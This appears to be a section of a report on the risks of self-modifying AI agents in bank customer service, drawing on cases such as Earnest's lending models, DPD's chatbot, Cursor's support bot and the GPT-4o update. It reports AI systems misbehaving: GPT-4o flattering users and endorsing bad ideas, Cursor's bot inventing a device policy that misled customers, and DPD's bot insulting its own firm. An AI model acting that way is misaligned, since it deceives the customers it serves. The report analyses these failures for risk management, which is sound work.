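In the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the state alleges that the student lender Earnest used a loan refinancing model that scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college. It alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, and that a separate rule automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card. Earnest denies the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle, as the office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*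 (2025).

Several of the allegations concern how Earnest changed and recorded its lending criteria. Its policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but the officer never received any certifications. A bank can similarly have a sound rule for approving its agent's edits and not notice that nobody follows it.

When Earnest employees rejected an applicant, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked reasons that had counted, such as the college default rate, so they picked a different reason. Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed, an employee had to work out why the lending model had rejected the applicant, without being able to see how it had produced that result. An employee who drafts refusal letters for a self-modifying agent would be in the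 same position if the bank did not save the agent's rules.

The state also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to reproduce decisions its staff had made with few written guidelines. Until 2018 underwriters could override the model in practice, and they discussed their own biases in internal messages. People chose the training data, so this was not self-modification, but an agent that learns from its reviewers' overrides would pick up their habits in the same way, and could do so every night.

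Earnest must now keep an inventory of the models it uses, with each model's parameters and the dates it was active. For each automatic rejection rule, it must record the thresholds and when the rule applied. It must test its models for discrimination every year and define events, such as a model update, that call for extra tests. It must also be able to validate every reason in its refusal notices. These terms bind only Earnest. If another lender adopted them for an agent that rewrote its criteria nightly, it could end up testing for discrimination every day.

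Earnest stopped using the default rate in this model in September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement. The settlement requires Earnest to keep records of its decisions for four years, so a firm that met this standard could have deleted the relevant files long before anyone asked about them.

### Failures that followed a change

In January 2024 a UK customer of the delivery firm DPD asked its chatbot for help finding a missing parcel. When it could not help, he asked it to entertain him instead. It swore at him, wrote a poem about how useless it was and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. His screenshots spread widely on social media. DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for some years, but an error had occurred after a system update the day before. It said it had disabled the AI element immediately. It did not say what the update had changed, or whether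 DPD or a supplier had made it. Nobody sued, and the visible consequences were embarrassment and the loss of the AI part of the service while DPD repaired it.

The screenshots of DPD's chatbot appeared a day after the update. A bank that tested a similar chatbot by replaying old disputes after an update might have found nothing wrong, because few customers with a late parcel or a disputed charge ask for a poem. The test set would also need requests from people who are bored, angry or trying to cause trouble.

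An agent can also start giving wrong answers when something around it changes. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a program for writing code, asked why switching computers logged them out. Its support bot invented a policy that limited each subscription to one device, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). One of Cursor's founders said that no such policy existed and that the answer came from an AI support bot. The company had recently changed how it secured logins and was investigating whether that had caused the logouts. Some customers had already cancelled. The bot apparently had no information about the problem and supplied a plausible reason. A bank's change control should therefore include checking, for every product change, whether the agent that answers questions about the product needs new documents or a new test.

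Only one penalty here punished a firm for handling a change badly, and it did not involve AI. Orrick's *CFPB terminates its consent order with a credit union* (2025) reports that the credit union mishandled changes to its online banking platform, disrupting the service and allegedly leaving members without full access to their banking. Under an October 2024 order, it paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to commission an audit of its refunds. The Bureau ended the order in July 2025, after the credit union had met certain obligations, and waived any alleged non-compliance. Since the credit union was penalized for a change that people planned, firms should not expect leniency for one that an agent made overnight.

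OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, is the best-documented failure of a provider update. The company completed the rollout on 25 April 2025. Over the following days, users found that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It also combined several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The company had no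 test for flattery, and it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

People at OpenAI made and approved this change, so it was not self-modification either. But the failure closely resembles the one in Shao and colleagues' simulation, where an agent learned from ratings that refunds please customers.

The update went to ChatGPT. Businesses that had chosen a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface kept that version, but those using the label for whatever version ChatGPT was running were not protected from the change. A bank's choice of model label in a settings file can therefore determine whether its agent changes over a weekend.

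### No documented case of harmful self-modification

No public record appears to describe a customer service agent that harmed customers after modifying itself. The nearest well-known case is Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had it posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. The company attributed the posts to a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Tay was an experiment in conversation and did not handle customer service cases. Some of its worst posts came from users telling it to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much it had learned.

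The lack of cases could mean that self-modification is safe, but there are duller explanations. Few firms seem to run such agents for customers, although no survey has counted them. Firms also rarely publish enough for an outsider to recognise the cause:

| System | What is public about the cause | Could an outsider tell whether the system had changed itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Nothing about how it worked | No |
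| Aesthetify's chatbot | The clinic's account of how its contractor built it | Not with certainty |
| Hello Digit's algorithm | That it moved too much money, but not why | No |
| Earnest's models | Variables, rules and some dates, after an official investigation | Largely, because staff chose the variables and rules |
| DPD's chatbot | That the error followed a system update | No |
| Cursor's support bot | The founder's statement | No |
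| GPT-4o | OpenAI's account of the training and tests | Yes, OpenAI made the change |

In five of the seven cases, an outsider could not rule out self-modification from the public record, though it is unlikely in each, given their dates and the simplicity of most of the systems. For example, a firm whose agent had rewritten its own refund policy could truthfully announce that an error had followed a system update.

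Suppose that 20 firms run self-modifying agents for customers and that none has had a public failure. If every failure became public, the calculation used earlier for clean test cases would put the upper bound on the share of such agents that fail at 14%. If only one failure in ten became public, there would be a 12% chance of hearing of none even if all 20 agents had failed. The lack of public failures is therefore weak evidence that these agents are safe, and equally weak evidence that they have already done hidden damage.

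The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Moffatt and the DPD customer had screenshots, and both had received a strange or false statement that anyone could understand. When an agent applies too strict a rule, the customer sees an ordinary refusal. Earnest's applicants could hardly have known that their college's default rate counted against them until a state investigation revealed it. Wrongful refusals by a self-modifying agent are probably the failures least likely to reach the news, although they may harm customers the most.

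Some reports are too weak to use. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a chatbot that reportedly offered 80% off in February 2026 to a customer who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The only source is an anonymous Reddit post, so nobody can check whether this happened. Public databases depend on what volunteers and editors notice, so cases can appear late. The AI Incident Database added *Incident 1222* (2025), on Hello Digit, in October 2025, more than three years after the order against the company.

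A well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible, and a ruling shows who had to pay and why, but neither shows how often such failures happen. Suppose the bank's agent decides 500 disputes a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, which is about 180 customers a year. If one wronged customer in 10,000 obtained a published ruling, the bank would face one about every 55 years. A hundred such banks would wrong about 18,000 customers a year and face about two rulings. A rise to ten rulings a year could come from more errors, more agents or more customers willing to sue.

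Reports to regulators could fill part of this gap, because they do not depend on a customer complaining. The FCA's planned reporting of serious AI failures and near misses, which Legal 500 describes, should reveal some failures that never reach a court. But outsiders could work out how often agents fail only if the FCA also published how many agents were in use and how many decisions they made.
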